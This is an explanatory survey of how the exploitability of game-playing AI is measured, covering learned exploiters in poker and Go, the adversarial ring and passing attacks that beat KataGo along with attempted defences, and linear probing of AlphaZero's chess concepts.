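In no-limit hold'em, the learned exploiter won less than the best version of local best response. Timbers and colleagues trained their exploiter against a reproduction of Slumbot, one of the programs that Lisý and Bowling had tested, and it won 1,259 milliblinds a hand. Local best response had won up to 4,020 from the original Slumbot when it had to check or call through the first two betting rounds. Unless the reproduction was much stronger than the original, the learned exploiter missed over two-thirds of the weakness that this simple, hand-built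 method found. The versions of local best response without the check-or-call restriction won 522 and 763, less than the learned exploiter. Timbers and colleagues see this as a sign of how much local best response depends on poker-specific tuning. A tester in an unfamiliar game would not know which restriction to try.

The exploiter's learning curve also shows how hard it is to learn to beat a policy, which the final score doesn't measure. In Leduc hold'em, a policy that always folds and an approximate equilibrium stopped after seven iterations have nearly the same exploitability, exactly 1 and 1.01 respectively, but the exploiter took longer to learn to beat the second.

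### AlphaZero in Go

Timbers and colleagues trained two AlphaZero agents that differed in how they learned to evaluate positions. One learned from the final result of each game, and the other from an estimate made 25 steps later. When they played each other, each using 800 simulations per move, the 25-step agent won about 77 percent of the games.

The exploiter won roughly 40 percent of its games against the 25-step agent and 20 percent against the other. Timbers and colleagues conclude that the weaker agent was less exploitable, and warn against choosing between the two by head-to-head results, which do not measure exploitability.

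These figures can't support that ranking. Averaged over both colours, a copy of AlphaZero would win half its games against AlphaZero, so an exploiter that wins 20 or 40 percent does worse than a copy would. If a win counts +1 and a loss −1, the exploiter's average payoff is −0.6 or −0.2. Exploitability can never be negative, so these payoffs are uninformative as lower bounds on it.

Timbers and colleagues then made the exploiter's task easier at first by training it against AlphaZero with one simulation per move, which plays much like the bare network. They kept the exploiter's weights and raised the target's simulations to 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800. The exploiter now won about 90 percent of its games. If that holds for both colours, exploitability is at least 0.8 out of a possible 1.

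The target at the last stage was as strong as before, but the exploiter had a different starting point and more training in total. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects. The different starting point probably helped, because a beginner almost never beats full-strength AlphaZero and so has few wins to learn from.

The exploiter simulated its opponent using only the move probabilities from AlphaZero's network, although the real opponent searched before every move. Any weakness the exploiter learned to use therefore remained even when AlphaZero searched with 800 simulations. KataGo later lost to exploiters trained in a similar way.

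These tests require a lot of compute. Each experiment used about 128 specialised chips to play games and four more to train the network. Training ran for 100,000 steps of 2,048 positions each, or about 205 million positions in total. A tester with a hundredth of that compute might have found no weaknesses and reported AlphaZero as robust.

### Ten exploiters for each seat

*NashDreamer*, the 2026 paper on training with a learned model of the game, reports its exploiter budget more completely than is usual. It uses exact NashConv in its smaller games and trained exploiters in two larger ones, Goofspiel with 13 cards and Battleship on a 5×5 board.

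The procedure freezes a trained policy and, for each seat, trains ten exploiters against it with PPO for 3,000 steps each. The exploiters differ only in their random seed, do no search, and have no model of the target. Each then plays 100,000 games. The estimate for a seat is the highest score among its ten exploiters, and the sum of the two seats' estimates is an approximate NashConv.

The researchers trained each method ten times, so a single figure in their results summarises 200 exploiters. Their budget of 3,000 steps is a tenth of the longest training run they tested. They argue this is enough because learning to beat a fixed opponent is much easier than finding an equilibrium.

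The table gives the results after 30,000 training steps. "Highest" is the worst case for the policy, and "average" is the mean over the ten exploiters. RNaD stands for Regularised Nash Dynamics and MMD for magnetic mirror descent. Replay means the method also trains on stored games.

| Training method | Goofspiel, highest | Goofspiel, average | Battleship, highest | Battleship, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
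| MMD | 0.732 | 0.684 | 1.022 | 0.831 |
| MMD with learned model | 0.763 | 0.708 | 0.817 | 0.612 |
| RNaD | 0.356 | 0.279 | 1.155 | 0.937 |
| RNaD with replay | 0.499 | 0.434 | 1.223 | 1.007 |
| RNaD with learned model | 0.168 | 0.093 | 1.169 | 0.912 |

The highest score is the right one for a lower bound, since one successful exploiter is enough to prove a weakness. Averaging the scores instead lowers the Battleship figures by about 0.2 and the measured NashConv of the best Goofspiel policy by almost half. It also reverses the order of RNaD with and without the learned model in Battleship, although that difference is well within the variation between training runs. A tester who trained only one exploiter would usually get a score closer to the average.

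Taking the highest of ten noisy scores pushes the estimate up. With 100,000 games and payoffs between −1 and 1, chance could add about 0.005 per seat, which is too little to matter here.

A best response to a policy must earn at least as much as the policy earns against itself, because copying the policy is always an option. An exploiter that earns less hasn't found a best response. This happened in one cell, the Goofspiel average of 0.093, for two of the ten training runs, and *NashDreamer* marks the cell as a sign that the exploiters' budget was too small. The cell's stated range, 0.093 ± 0.134, extends below zero, which is impossible for a true NashConv. None of the highest-score figures has this problem.

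The check failed on the policy that looked hardest to exploit, where an inadequate budget is most likely to go unnoticed. Using the same budget against every policy does not fully solve this, because some policies take longer to learn to beat, as the Leduc experiment showed. Passing the check shows only that the exploiter did at least as well as a copy of the target, not how much more a better exploiter could win.

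Even so, these figures show differences that do not appear in head-to-head matches. In 13-card Goofspiel, RNaD with the learned model has less than half the approximate NashConv of plain RNaD, yet matches between the methods showed no difference in win rate.

### Superhuman play in Stratego and Generals.io

DeepNash, the strongest earlier Stratego program, reached an all-time top-three ranking on the Gravon online platform in 2022 but was still weaker than the best humans (Perolat et al., 2022). *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky et al., 2025) claims the first superhuman result, for a program called Ataraxos. Ataraxos trains by regularised self-play and, unlike DeepNash, also searches during play. Before a move, it uses a separate network to sample many possible arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces, plays out each candidate move, and adjusts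 its policy towards the moves that did well.

The main test of Ataraxos was a 20-game series against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. The researchers designed it to give him a chance to find weaknesses. They spread the games over three weeks, told him that Ataraxos would not adapt to his play, and paid him $1,000 plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion and one of DeepNash's developers, considered the arrangement a large handicap for Ataraxos.

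*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports a much longer public trial of an agent for the two-player version of Generals.io. Players expand across a grid, see only the squares near their own territory, and try to capture a hidden enemy base. The agent trained for seven days on four GPUs, using PPO and self-play against its current version only. It then played on the public ladder for two months and finished first in all ten weekly standings.

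| Program | Opponents | Games | Program's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ataraxos | Niemeijer | 20 (15 wins, 1 loss, 4 draws) | 85% |
| Ataraxos | Visitors at the 2025 world championship | 40 (38 wins, 2 losses) | 95% |
| Generals.io agent | All rated ladder opponents | 1,147 | 82.5% |
| Generals.io agent | One of the two strongest humans | 256 (189 wins, 67 losses) | 74% |
| Generals.io agent | The other of the two | 50 (32 wins, 18 losses) | 64% |

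Ataraxos also has a version for Barrage, a faster form of Stratego with eight pieces per side. It played four 50-game series against three of the four top-ranked humans and won every series.

The statistical evidence that the agents are better than these opponents is reasonably good. Sokota and colleagues calculate a p-value below 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ for the Niemeijer series, but this assumes the games were independent, which they say was far from true. The number matches the chance of at least 15 heads in 16 coin tosses, so it leaves out the four draws. The 32–18 result in Generals.io is weaker evidence, since an agent evenly matched with its opponent would do at least that well about 3 percent of the time. The ladder record adds a much wider range of opponents, and Straka and colleagues report that the agent won 70 percent of its games against those rated 100 or above.

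These matches are mostly evidence of how exploitable the losers are. If Niemeijer had played one fixed policy throughout, Ataraxos's 85 percent score would suggest that his policy is exploitable for about 0.7 a game, on a scale where a win is worth 1. The series also tests Ataraxos, with Niemeijer as the exploiter, but he scored only 15 percent. By the check used in *NashDreamer*, an exploiter who does worse against the target than a copy of the target would has failed to find a best response, so neither Niemeijer nor either of the two leading Generals.io players found one.

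Human opponents also play far fewer games than a trained exploiter. An exploiter trained for 3,000 steps on batches of 64 games trains on about 192,000 games if every batch is new, while Niemeijer played 20. People learn much faster from each game, and regular players on the ladder had two months to study the Generals.io agent. But a final score doesn't show whether anyone was getting closer to finding a weakness. The 67 losses in 256 games would be more worrying if most of them had come near the end.

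Ataraxos's development suggests that a program can play better without becoming harder to exploit. Its training gradually reduces regularisation. Sokota and colleagues found that reducing it too fast produced rapid early gains but left the program too predictable and often easy to exploit. A tester looking only at early match results would have preferred that version.

Theory doesn't fill the gap either. Ataraxos's training builds on magnetic mirror descent. According to *NashDreamer*, that method converges with fixed regularisation to a policy that is still exploitable to some degree, and there is no known convergence result for regularisation that shrinks over time. The Generals.io agent uses a similar but simpler method. Straka and colleagues present their work as continuing the study by Rudolph and colleagues, but that study measured exploitability, which ladder results do not measure.

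Ataraxos learns to guess hidden pieces by playing against itself, and its search also assumes that the opponent plays as it does. This kind of guessing made Li and colleagues' card-game programs more exploitable, and Ataraxos may have the same weakness against someone who arranges pieces in ways it would never choose. Its developers trained the guessing network to cope better with unfamiliar opponents. Niemeijer failed to exploit any such weakness, which is some evidence that doing so isn't easy.

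Training an exploiter would be the natural way to find out, but that is difficult in Stratego. ISMCTS-BR needs the exact probability of every possible hidden arrangement, and Stratego has more than 10³³ of them, compared with 1,326 possible hands in hold'em. Timbers and colleagues suggest replacing exact probabilities with a learned model in such games. Ataraxos's guessing network is already close to such a model, because it predicts the hidden pieces of a player who plays like Ataraxos.

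Computing time is another obstacle. Games averaged about 1,280 moves during training, so Ataraxos would make about 640 moves in a game against an exploiter. It spent 1.26 seconds on each move in the Niemeijer series. At that rate, training a single exploiter to play one side for 192,000 games would take about 43,000 GPU-hours if each search occupied one GPU, whereas training Ataraxos took roughly 3,100. A tester could avoid most of this computation by switching off the search, but the result would then apply to a different player. The Go experiment suggests a compromise, in which the exploiter trains against the network without search and plays the full program only at the end.

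### More than two players

No-press Diplomacy is a war game for seven players who move simultaneously and cannot talk to each other. Researchers usually test a Diplomacy policy by putting one exploiter in a game with six copies of it. If all seven played equally well, each would average a seventh of the total score over games that rotate the starting positions.

Suppose the exploiter doubles its share from one-seventh to two-sevenths. It has gained by changing only its own play, so the seven copies were not in equilibrium. But the other six copies now divide five-sevenths, so each one's share falls only from 14.3 to 11.9 percent. Because the exploiter's gain is spread over six targets, we can infer little from it about how badly any one of them could do.

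A failed exploiter is also less reassuring than in a two-player game. Even a proof that no single player can gain against six copies of the policy would not show that one copy is safe against six strangers. They might all attack it first, even without communicating, and reduce its share to zero. Testing for this requires training six exploiters together against one copy.

Some of those opponents might lower their own scores by attacking. An exploiter trained only to raise its own score would learn to avoid such attacks, so the usual test would miss a player willing to lose to make the policy lose too.

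## KataGo, a superhuman Go program beaten by a weak opponent

In 2022 KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program, and its developer, David Wu, had released its whole training history. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent that beat KataGo in over 95 percent of games, at settings where KataGo plays far better than any human. This opponent loses to beginners. Timbers and colleagues had already trained an exploiter that beat AlphaZero, but AlphaZero is proprietary. Because KataGo is public, other people could reproduce the attack, learn to carry it out by hand and try to fix the flaw.

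### How the attack works

Wang and colleagues call the exploiter the adversary and its target the victim. The adversary has gray-box access, which means it can feed any board position to KataGo's network and read the outputs but can't see the weights. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has this much access. KataGo doesn't change during the attack. In the games, the adversary can only place stones or pass.

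The adversary trains much as AlphaZero does, except that it plays against a frozen KataGo instead of itself. It learns only from its own moves, because training on KataGo's moves would teach it to imitate KataGo.

The adversary also searches before each move, usually with 600 visits. Like the exploiter that Timbers and colleagues trained against AlphaZero, it draws the opponent's simulated replies from the frozen network's move probabilities. On its own turns, it picks the move c with the highest value of

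V(c) + α · p(c) · √(N − 1) / (1 + n(c))

Here V(c) is the average win estimate over the positions already examined after the move c, and p(c) is the probability that the adversary's network assigns to c. N and n(c) are the numbers of visits to the current position and to c, and α sets how widely the search explores. Because the adversary doesn't choose a move on KataGo's turns, the search leaves those turns out of both counts unless the game ends there.

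Drawing replies directly from the network treats KataGo as a player that doesn't search. Running KataGo's search at every simulated turn is more accurate, but it multiplies the computation by KataGo's number of visits, so Wang and colleagues mostly used the faster method.

The adversary starts with random weights and at first loses almost every game. KataGo's training method helps because it also trains the network to predict details such as who will own each point of the board, so the adversary can learn from games it loses. The researchers also used a curriculum of increasingly strong opponents. The adversary that eventually beat KataGo playing with search started against a very early KataGo network without search, and moved on to a later network whenever its win rate passed 50 percent. After it reached the June 2022 network, its opponent's search was increased from 2 visits up to 131,072.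 For most of this stage, the adversary had to win 75 percent of its games before each increase.

The adversary's own network is small. Evaluating a position with it takes about a forty-eighth of the computation that KataGo's network needs.

### Passing too early

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a 19×19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and a player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. The game ends when both players pass in a row. Each player scores the points their stones occupy plus the empty areas that only their stones border. White gets 6.5 extra points for moving second, so there are no draws.

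The first successful adversary takes one corner and scatters a few stones over the rest of the board, where KataGo surrounds them. Human players would agree that these stones are doomed and remove them before counting. The computer rules in these games remove stones only inside areas that an algorithm can prove secure. The other scattered stones stay on the board, and the empty areas around them count for neither player because they border both colours. KataGo could capture these stones in a few moves, but it passes. The adversary then passes too and wins on the points in its corner.

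This adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo's network without search, after training with 0.13 percent of KataGo's compute. In a separate sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247. After KataGo's final move, its estimated chance of winning was always above 99.5 percent and its predicted margin of victory averaged 134.5 points, but it was one move away from losing by an average of 86 points.

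Wang and colleagues had switched off KataGo's optional features for human-style scoring, and KataGo had trained on these computer rules at least as often as on any others, so its play is hard to defend as sensible by human conventions. An opponent playing random legal moves near the edge of the board also won 45 percent of its games as White against the network without search.

A little search protects KataGo from this adversary, which couldn't exploit it at 32 visits or more. Wang and colleagues also wrote a patch that stops KataGo from passing until passing cannot change the result. The adversary then lost all 1,600 test games, which confirms that KataGo had been losing because it passed. But the patch created a new weakness. Go has standoffs in which whoever moves first loses stones, and a program that may not pass has to move first. Another adversary, trained from an early KataGo network,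 learned to win consistently by setting up these standoffs.

### A ring of stones

Wang and colleagues then repeated the attack against the patched KataGo. The new adversary places a small group that looks dead, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of its own stones. Over the next hundred moves or so, the adversary builds a looser ring outside KataGo's. KataGo's ring then has enemy stones on both sides and is running out of adjacent empty points. KataGo can still save the ring, for instance by capturing the small group in the middle. It plays elsewhere instead, and the adversary captures the whole ring.

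In one game the researchers describe, the adversary starts the inner group at move 20 and begins to surround KataGo at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could still save the ring with moves that someone with a few months' experience might find. For most of a typical game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent. The estimate then drops sharply, often one move before the capture. In six sample games on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary wins by 106.5 to 137.5 points.

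| KataGo version | Visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | 1 (no search) | 1,048 | 100% |
| Patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Unpatched | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Unpatched | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Unpatched | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

If the games were split evenly between the colours, the 97.3 percent win rate implies that KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 visits is at least about 0.95, out of a possible 1. The last row is based on only 50 games, so the true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58 to 84 percent. KataGo needs over an hour per move for ten million visits, even on high-end consumer hardware.

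Training this adversary took 2,223 V100 GPU-days, just under 14 percent of the researchers' estimate of KataGo's training compute, or 10 percent by a later estimate. Most of its training games took little compute, but the amount needed rose steeply once KataGo was searching heavily. An earlier version, trained with 7.6 percent of KataGo's compute, won 94 percent of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

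These figures are lower bounds, as with any trained exploiter. The adversary lost nine of its 50 games against KataGo at a million visits, but it had reached a winning position in five of those nine. When Wang and colleagues made it simulate KataGo's search as well, it found the winning move in all five positions, twice with only ten simulated visits. If it had won those five games, its win rate would have been 92 percent instead of 82.

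More search helps KataGo, but the adversary also adapted to deeper search. The researchers took ten positions in which KataGo, at 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to save the game. At 500,000 visits, it chose a winning move in eight of them. An older version of the adversary, trained only against light search, left an average of 6.4 moves between KataGo's decisive mistake and the capture. The fully trained version left 8.4 against KataGo at ten million visits, so the search has to look further ahead to detect the loss. In five positions from games that KataGo lost at a million visits, it still chose a losing move at a billion.

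### Why losing to amateurs matters

A program that beats KataGo may be exploiting a specific fault, or it may simply be a better Go player because it was trained more efficiently. To distinguish between these explanations, Wang and colleagues tested the adversary against people. One of them, a Go novice, beat the adversary by 36.5 points with Black and 65.5 with White. The researchers also ran the adversary for a month on KGS, a public Go server, where it played over 2,300 games and settled at around 17 kyu, a novice's rank.

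The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and a novice beats the adversary, so no single scale of playing strength can rank them. The adversary must be exploiting something in KataGo's play that is absent from a novice's. However, the adversary's search treated its human opponents as if they were KataGo, which may have hurt its play against them. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of those opponents would have helped much, because the adversary also did badly against some other versions of KataGo.

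The result is some evidence against the spinning-top hypothesis of Czarnecki and colleagues, which holds that cycles become rare among the strongest strategies. They did acknowledge, however, that training might find odd, weak strategies like the one that beat KataGo.

Two other superhuman programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, share this fault. Without further training, the adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the adversary's search was still simulating KataGo's replies instead of its actual opponent's, and even the best humans almost never beat these programs.

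Kellin Pelrine, an expert player on the team, learned the attack from the adversary's game records and carried it out without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then playing on KGS, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that would let a human professional beat almost anyone. Other people have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt. Finding the attack took a million training games and access to the network's outputs, but using it requires neither, so keeping a program private gives little protection if a similar one is public.

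KataGo's developer already knew that it misjudged such positions. Posting as lightvector in the forum discussion *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, he said the weakness was discovered around 2020 or 2021. He recalled that Leela Zero and ELF shared it, and thought MiniGo did too. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had used it to win games before their attack. Knowing which positions a network misjudges doesn't show whether an opponent can force the network into one of them.

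### What the activations show

To find out why KataGo misjudges rings, Wang and colleagues made pairs of nearly identical positions, one with a complete ring and one with a broken ring. In one pair, taken from a real game, they changed the colour of a single stone. This altered the score by at most one point and didn't change the best move or which groups would survive. But many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently. These comparisons link the error to the ring itself, because little else changed.

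The researchers then compared the network's internal activations on each pair. Each layer has 256 channels, and each channel is a 19×19 grid with one number for each point on the board. At layer 26, two channels, which they label M4 and K15, differed strongly across the entire board. Earlier layers showed no comparable pattern. The same two channels stood out in a position built by hand and, more faintly, in one where the ring was safe from capture. In a control pair, where the ring was already broken and the changed stone did not affect it, the two channels looked normal.

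They also compared the June 2022 network with a later one that had trained on ring positions. Given the same ring, the two networks again differed most in these channels, so the additional training had its largest effect in the same channels as breaking the ring.

This narrows down where to look, but it doesn't explain the failure. Wang and colleagues note that the two networks start to diverge at around layer 21, so the problem may start before layer 26. The channels might detect rings, or they might carry a mistaken evaluation computed in earlier layers. Their sign flips depending on whose turn it is, and they change over the whole board, as one would expect of an estimate of who is winning. If they are such an estimate, they result from an error made earlier in the network.

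Activation patching could test this by copying the activations of channels M4 and K15 from the run on the broken-ring position into the run on the complete ring, then checking whether KataGo's evaluation changes. If the evaluation became correct, the channels would be carrying the error. If it stayed wrong, other activations must also be carrying it. Wang and colleagues only compared activations, so their evidence is correlational.

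Wu suggested that KataGo has trouble with groups that loop round and rejoin themselves, unlike ordinary groups, which branch like a tree. Even a complete account of how the network computes the wrong answer would not explain why training produced that computation or show whether different training would avoid it.

### Three defences

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried three ways to remove the weakness, then trained new adversaries against each defended program. Go looked like a favourable case for defence because the programs are already far better than humans and an attacker can make only legal moves.

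The programs were judged by three standards. A program is human-robust if there is no point in a game where an ordinarily skilled human could take over some of its decisions and reliably get a much better result. Its training-compute robustness is the smallest amount of computation that can produce a winning adversary. Training a winning adversary gives only an upper limit on this amount, because a better method might need less. Inference-compute robustness measures how quickly the program's results improve when it searches more.

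The table gives the results of the retrained attacks. The compute shares include the compute used to train any earlier adversary that the new one started from.

| Defended program | New attack | Program's visits | Attack's win rate | Attack's compute as share of program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
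| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, ninth adversary | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, "atari" adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, "stall" adversary | 512 | 91% | 9% |
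| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

#### Seeded positions

Wu added the first defence to KataGo's official training in December 2022. He hand-picked positions in which the ring attack was under way and started about 0.08 percent of self-play games from them. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary won 118 of 2,000 games against KataGo's network without search and none of 400 against it with search.

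Wang and colleagues continued training their adversary against the May 2023 network, and it won 47 percent of its games at 4,096 visits. The adversary also became more specialised, with its win rate against the original June 2022 network falling from 97 to 56 percent.

Tseng and colleagues attacked later KataGo networks and found a fault unrelated to rings. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly offers the adversary two stones. Normally it could then capture a stone back, but here that move would repeat an earlier whole-board position, which Go forbids. The delay lets one of the adversary's dead groups come back to life. KataGo had trained with this rule, and one of its network's inputs even marks the moves that the rule forbids.

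In February 2024 Wu added positions from the gift attack and the latest ring attack to the training data. By May the gift attack won none of 200 games at 512 visits, and the ring attack's win rate had fallen from 65 to 3 percent at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained an adversary that builds a larger, oblong ring, and it won 75 percent of its games. The last stage of its training took 293 processor-days. Excluding the training of the adversary it started from, the new attack took about 0.7 percent of the compute used to train KataGo.

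Each repair worked well against the attack it was designed for, so a developer who tested only against known attacks would have concluded in early 2023, and again in 2024, that the problem was nearly solved.

#### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues next automated the process. Starting from the June 2022 network, they trained the program against the latest adversary, trained the adversary against the improved program, and repeated this nine times. The program played 18 percent of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself. In each round, it quickly learned to win over 95 percent of games against the latest adversary at 256 visits while keeping its defences against the earlier ones.

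KataGo did not learn to handle rings in general. The successive attacks differed in the size and position of the ring and in the shape of the group inside it. These differences hardly matter to a human defender. The ninth adversary still won 42 percent of its games at 65,536 visits.

The researchers also trained two adversaries that were not used in the nine rounds. One leaves many of its own stones in atari, meaning that the program could capture them on its next move. *Beyond the Board* (2024), a post by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes how this adversary also leads the program to build part of the ring from bamboo joints. A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones facing each other across a gap, and it is usually strong because the owner can answer either attempt to cut it.

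This adversary won 81 percent of games at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096, and the other new adversary also failed against heavy search. After the nine rounds, a new attacker therefore needs more computation to beat this program at high search than the original attacker needed to beat KataGo. But the defence also seems to have made the program worse at ordinary Go, since the undefended June 2022 network beats it in 66 percent of games when both use 4,096 visits.

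More rounds might eventually cover enough kinds of ring, but finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to defend against them. Tseng and colleagues think the best hope for this approach is a way to generate varied attacks with less computation.

#### A different network

KataGo and the other vulnerable programs use convolutional networks, which build up a representation of the board by combining information from neighbouring points. Wu had proposed that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule might fail for large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly.

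It learned entirely from games against itself. At 32,768 visits it reached the level of top humans, and it won two of three games against professionals. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes it as just short of superhuman. The original adversary had never played against it but won 2.5 percent of games at 512 visits. After further training, the adversary won 78 percent of games at 65,536 visits.

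The compute share of 467 percent looks very different from the others because the transformer was trained for only 563 processor-days, compared with tens of thousands for KataGo. The adversary's further training alone took about 409 processor-days, so the experiment doesn't show that the transformer can be attacked with little compute. But it shows that a program without a convolutional network can have the weakness, although Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid it.

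None of the defended programs is human-robust. An amateur who took over at the right moment could almost always save the game by capturing the group inside the ring or by not offering the gift. A human expert could also carry out several of the new attacks by hand.

The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024. That same month, the KataGo project began releasing a larger and stronger type of network, which Tseng and colleagues did not test. The win rates in the table are past results for the networks tested and don't measure how well current versions would stand up to a new adversary.

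### Is self-play the cause?

Tseng and colleagues found the weakness in a transformer and name self-play as a likely remaining cause. A program that only plays opponents with its own strength and style may never explore some kinds of position. It could learn a way of judging groups that works in all its own games but fails on rings. This account fits Wu's observation that rings are normally very rare, and the fact that several separately built programs share the weakness.

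This argument by elimination does not rule out other explanations, since all these programs also learn from tree search and use deep networks. Elsewhere in the paper, Tseng and colleagues more cautiously describe the problem as a weakness of either AlphaZero-style training or deep learning in general.

Their second defence also counts against the simplest version of the self-play explanation. For nine rounds, the program played nearly a fifth of its games against opponents trying to build rings around it. If the only problem had been a lack of unfamiliar opponents, those games should have largely fixed it. Instead the program learned each kind of ring separately, which suggests that the network also generalises poorly from one kind to another. A defender of the self-play explanation could answer that each round supplied only one new opponent, which kept repeating the one attack it had found.

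Separating these explanations would require changing the training opponents while keeping the network, the search and the amount of computation the same. Tseng and colleagues suggest trying PSRO, which trains against a growing set of policies, or DeepNash's regularised training. It is unclear whether either would help, because PSRO did badly in Rudolph and colleagues' tests and nobody has measured DeepNash's exploitability in Stratego. A network trained only on records of human games would be another useful comparison. Rings are presumably rare in those games too, so if that network also misjudged them, the likelier cause would be a shortage of examples rather than self-play.

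## AlphaZero's chess concepts, found by probing and taught to grandmasters

Wang and colleagues searched KataGo's activations for the source of a known mistake. Researchers studying AlphaZero asked more generally whether a network that learned chess without seeing a human game computes anything a chess player would recognise. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found many such quantities in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, first released in 2021. That paper and a parallel study of the board game Hex began this line of research on AlphaZero-style programs. Later researchers looked for concepts in AlphaZero that nobody had defined beforehand and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

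### Reading a concept from activations

McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function that takes a chess position and returns a number. The simplest concepts return 1 or 0, for example to indicate whether the player to move still has both bishops. Others come from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine that scores a position by adding up separate terms for material, mobility, king safety, threats and so on. The researchers used these terms as concepts and wrote 116 more, including forks, pins and features of the pawn structure.

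AlphaZero's network has 20 blocks of layers. Each block outputs 16,384 activations, 256 for every square of the board. If z is the list of activations at one block and c is the concept's value, a linear probe predicts c as

g(z) = w · z + b

Training chooses the weights w and the constant b to minimise

average of (g(z) − c)² + λ × (sum of the absolute values of w)

AlphaZero's weights stay fixed while the probe is trained. For yes-or-no concepts, the probe also maps its output to a value between 0 and 1. The second term in the training objective pushes most of the probe's weights to zero, so the probe uses only a small share of the activations. A more flexible probe might compute the concept itself from the positions of the pieces, in which case its success would reveal little about AlphaZero.

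Each probe trained on between 50,000 and 100,000 positions from human games and was scored on positions it had not seen. For numerical concepts the score is

r² = 1 − (probe's squared error) / (squared error of always guessing the average)

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. McGrath and colleagues trained and scored probes for every concept at every block, using many checkpoints from AlphaZero's million training steps. Plotting the scores for one concept shows when in training, and at which blocks, probes could predict it.

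### What the network had learned

Probes predicted most concepts poorly until about 32,000 training steps, when many scores rose quickly. According to the longer preprint, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), a probe at the tenth block could predict Stockfish's total evaluation with an r² above 0.75 from 64,000 steps onwards. A second training run from a different random start gave very similar plots.

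In a well-trained network, probe scores for some concepts, such as threats and material imbalance, peak in the early blocks and then drop sharply. The later blocks may have used this information and discarded it, or they may encode it in a form that a linear probe can't read. Someone who probed only the last block could easily conclude that AlphaZero doesn't use information about threats. A few concepts, mostly about pawns, were never readable. The penalty on the probes' weights may be part of the reason, since there are usually more pawns to track than other pieces.

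McGrath and colleagues also looked at the positions where the probe's prediction of Stockfish's evaluation was furthest off. In all 12 where the prediction was too favourable to White, White could take Black's queen, often in the middle of an exchange of queens. Stockfish searches deeper during exchanges, so its evaluation function doesn't need to allow for the next capture. AlphaZero's network does need to allow for it, because the search may stop halfway through an exchange. A low r² can therefore mean either that the network lacks the concept or that it evaluates positions differently from Stockfish.

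To connect concepts with play, the researchers also used a handful of Stockfish's scores to predict AlphaZero's estimate of who is winning. Material began to matter at 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility at 32,000 or later. Before seeing these measurements, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion on the team, studied samples of 100 games between successive versions. He thought the 32,000-step version beat the 16,000-step one because it valued material better, and that king safety explained much of the next improvement. One expert's reading of a few hundred games is informal evidence, but it is based on how AlphaZero played, which the probes do not measure.

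### Readable information may go unused

The network's input describes the whole position, so later layers can't add information about it. They can only make that information easier to extract. A probe measures how easily a linear formula can extract a concept, which can be easy for reasons unrelated to the network's decisions. For example, a probe can read how many pieces a player has from an untrained network, which hasn't learned to use that number.

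McGrath and colleagues therefore compared their scores with three baselines: probes on the raw input, probes on a network with random weights, and probes trained to predict random numbers. No probe could predict the random numbers. If a probe can read a concept from the trained network but not from the input or the random network, training must have made the concept readable. These baselines don't show that the network uses the concept to choose moves, nor do they rule out that the probe is reading something else that usually accompanies the concept. For example, a player who is about to lose the queen in a human game may usually be in other trouble too, and testing on more human games would not separate the two.

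Changing a concept and checking whether the network's move changes would be better evidence than a correlation, but it is hard to change one chess concept alone. If a queen is pinned to its king, for example, moving it out of danger exposes the king to check, so the edit changes at least two concepts. One could instead alter the activations directly, but this might put the network into a state that no real position produces, where its output may be meaningless. McGrath and colleagues did neither, and describe their results as correlations. Other researchers have since intervened on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. They traced its look-ahead and found cases where later layers override correct moves.

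### Hex: probes and behaviour compared

Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, used probes and behavioural tests to study an AlphaZero-style agent that plays Hex on a 9×9 board. Hex has the same goal as Dark Hex, but both players can see all the pieces. Hex players learn standard patterns such as the bridge, in which two of a player's pieces are separated by two empty cells. If the opponent fills one, the player connects the pieces by filling the other.

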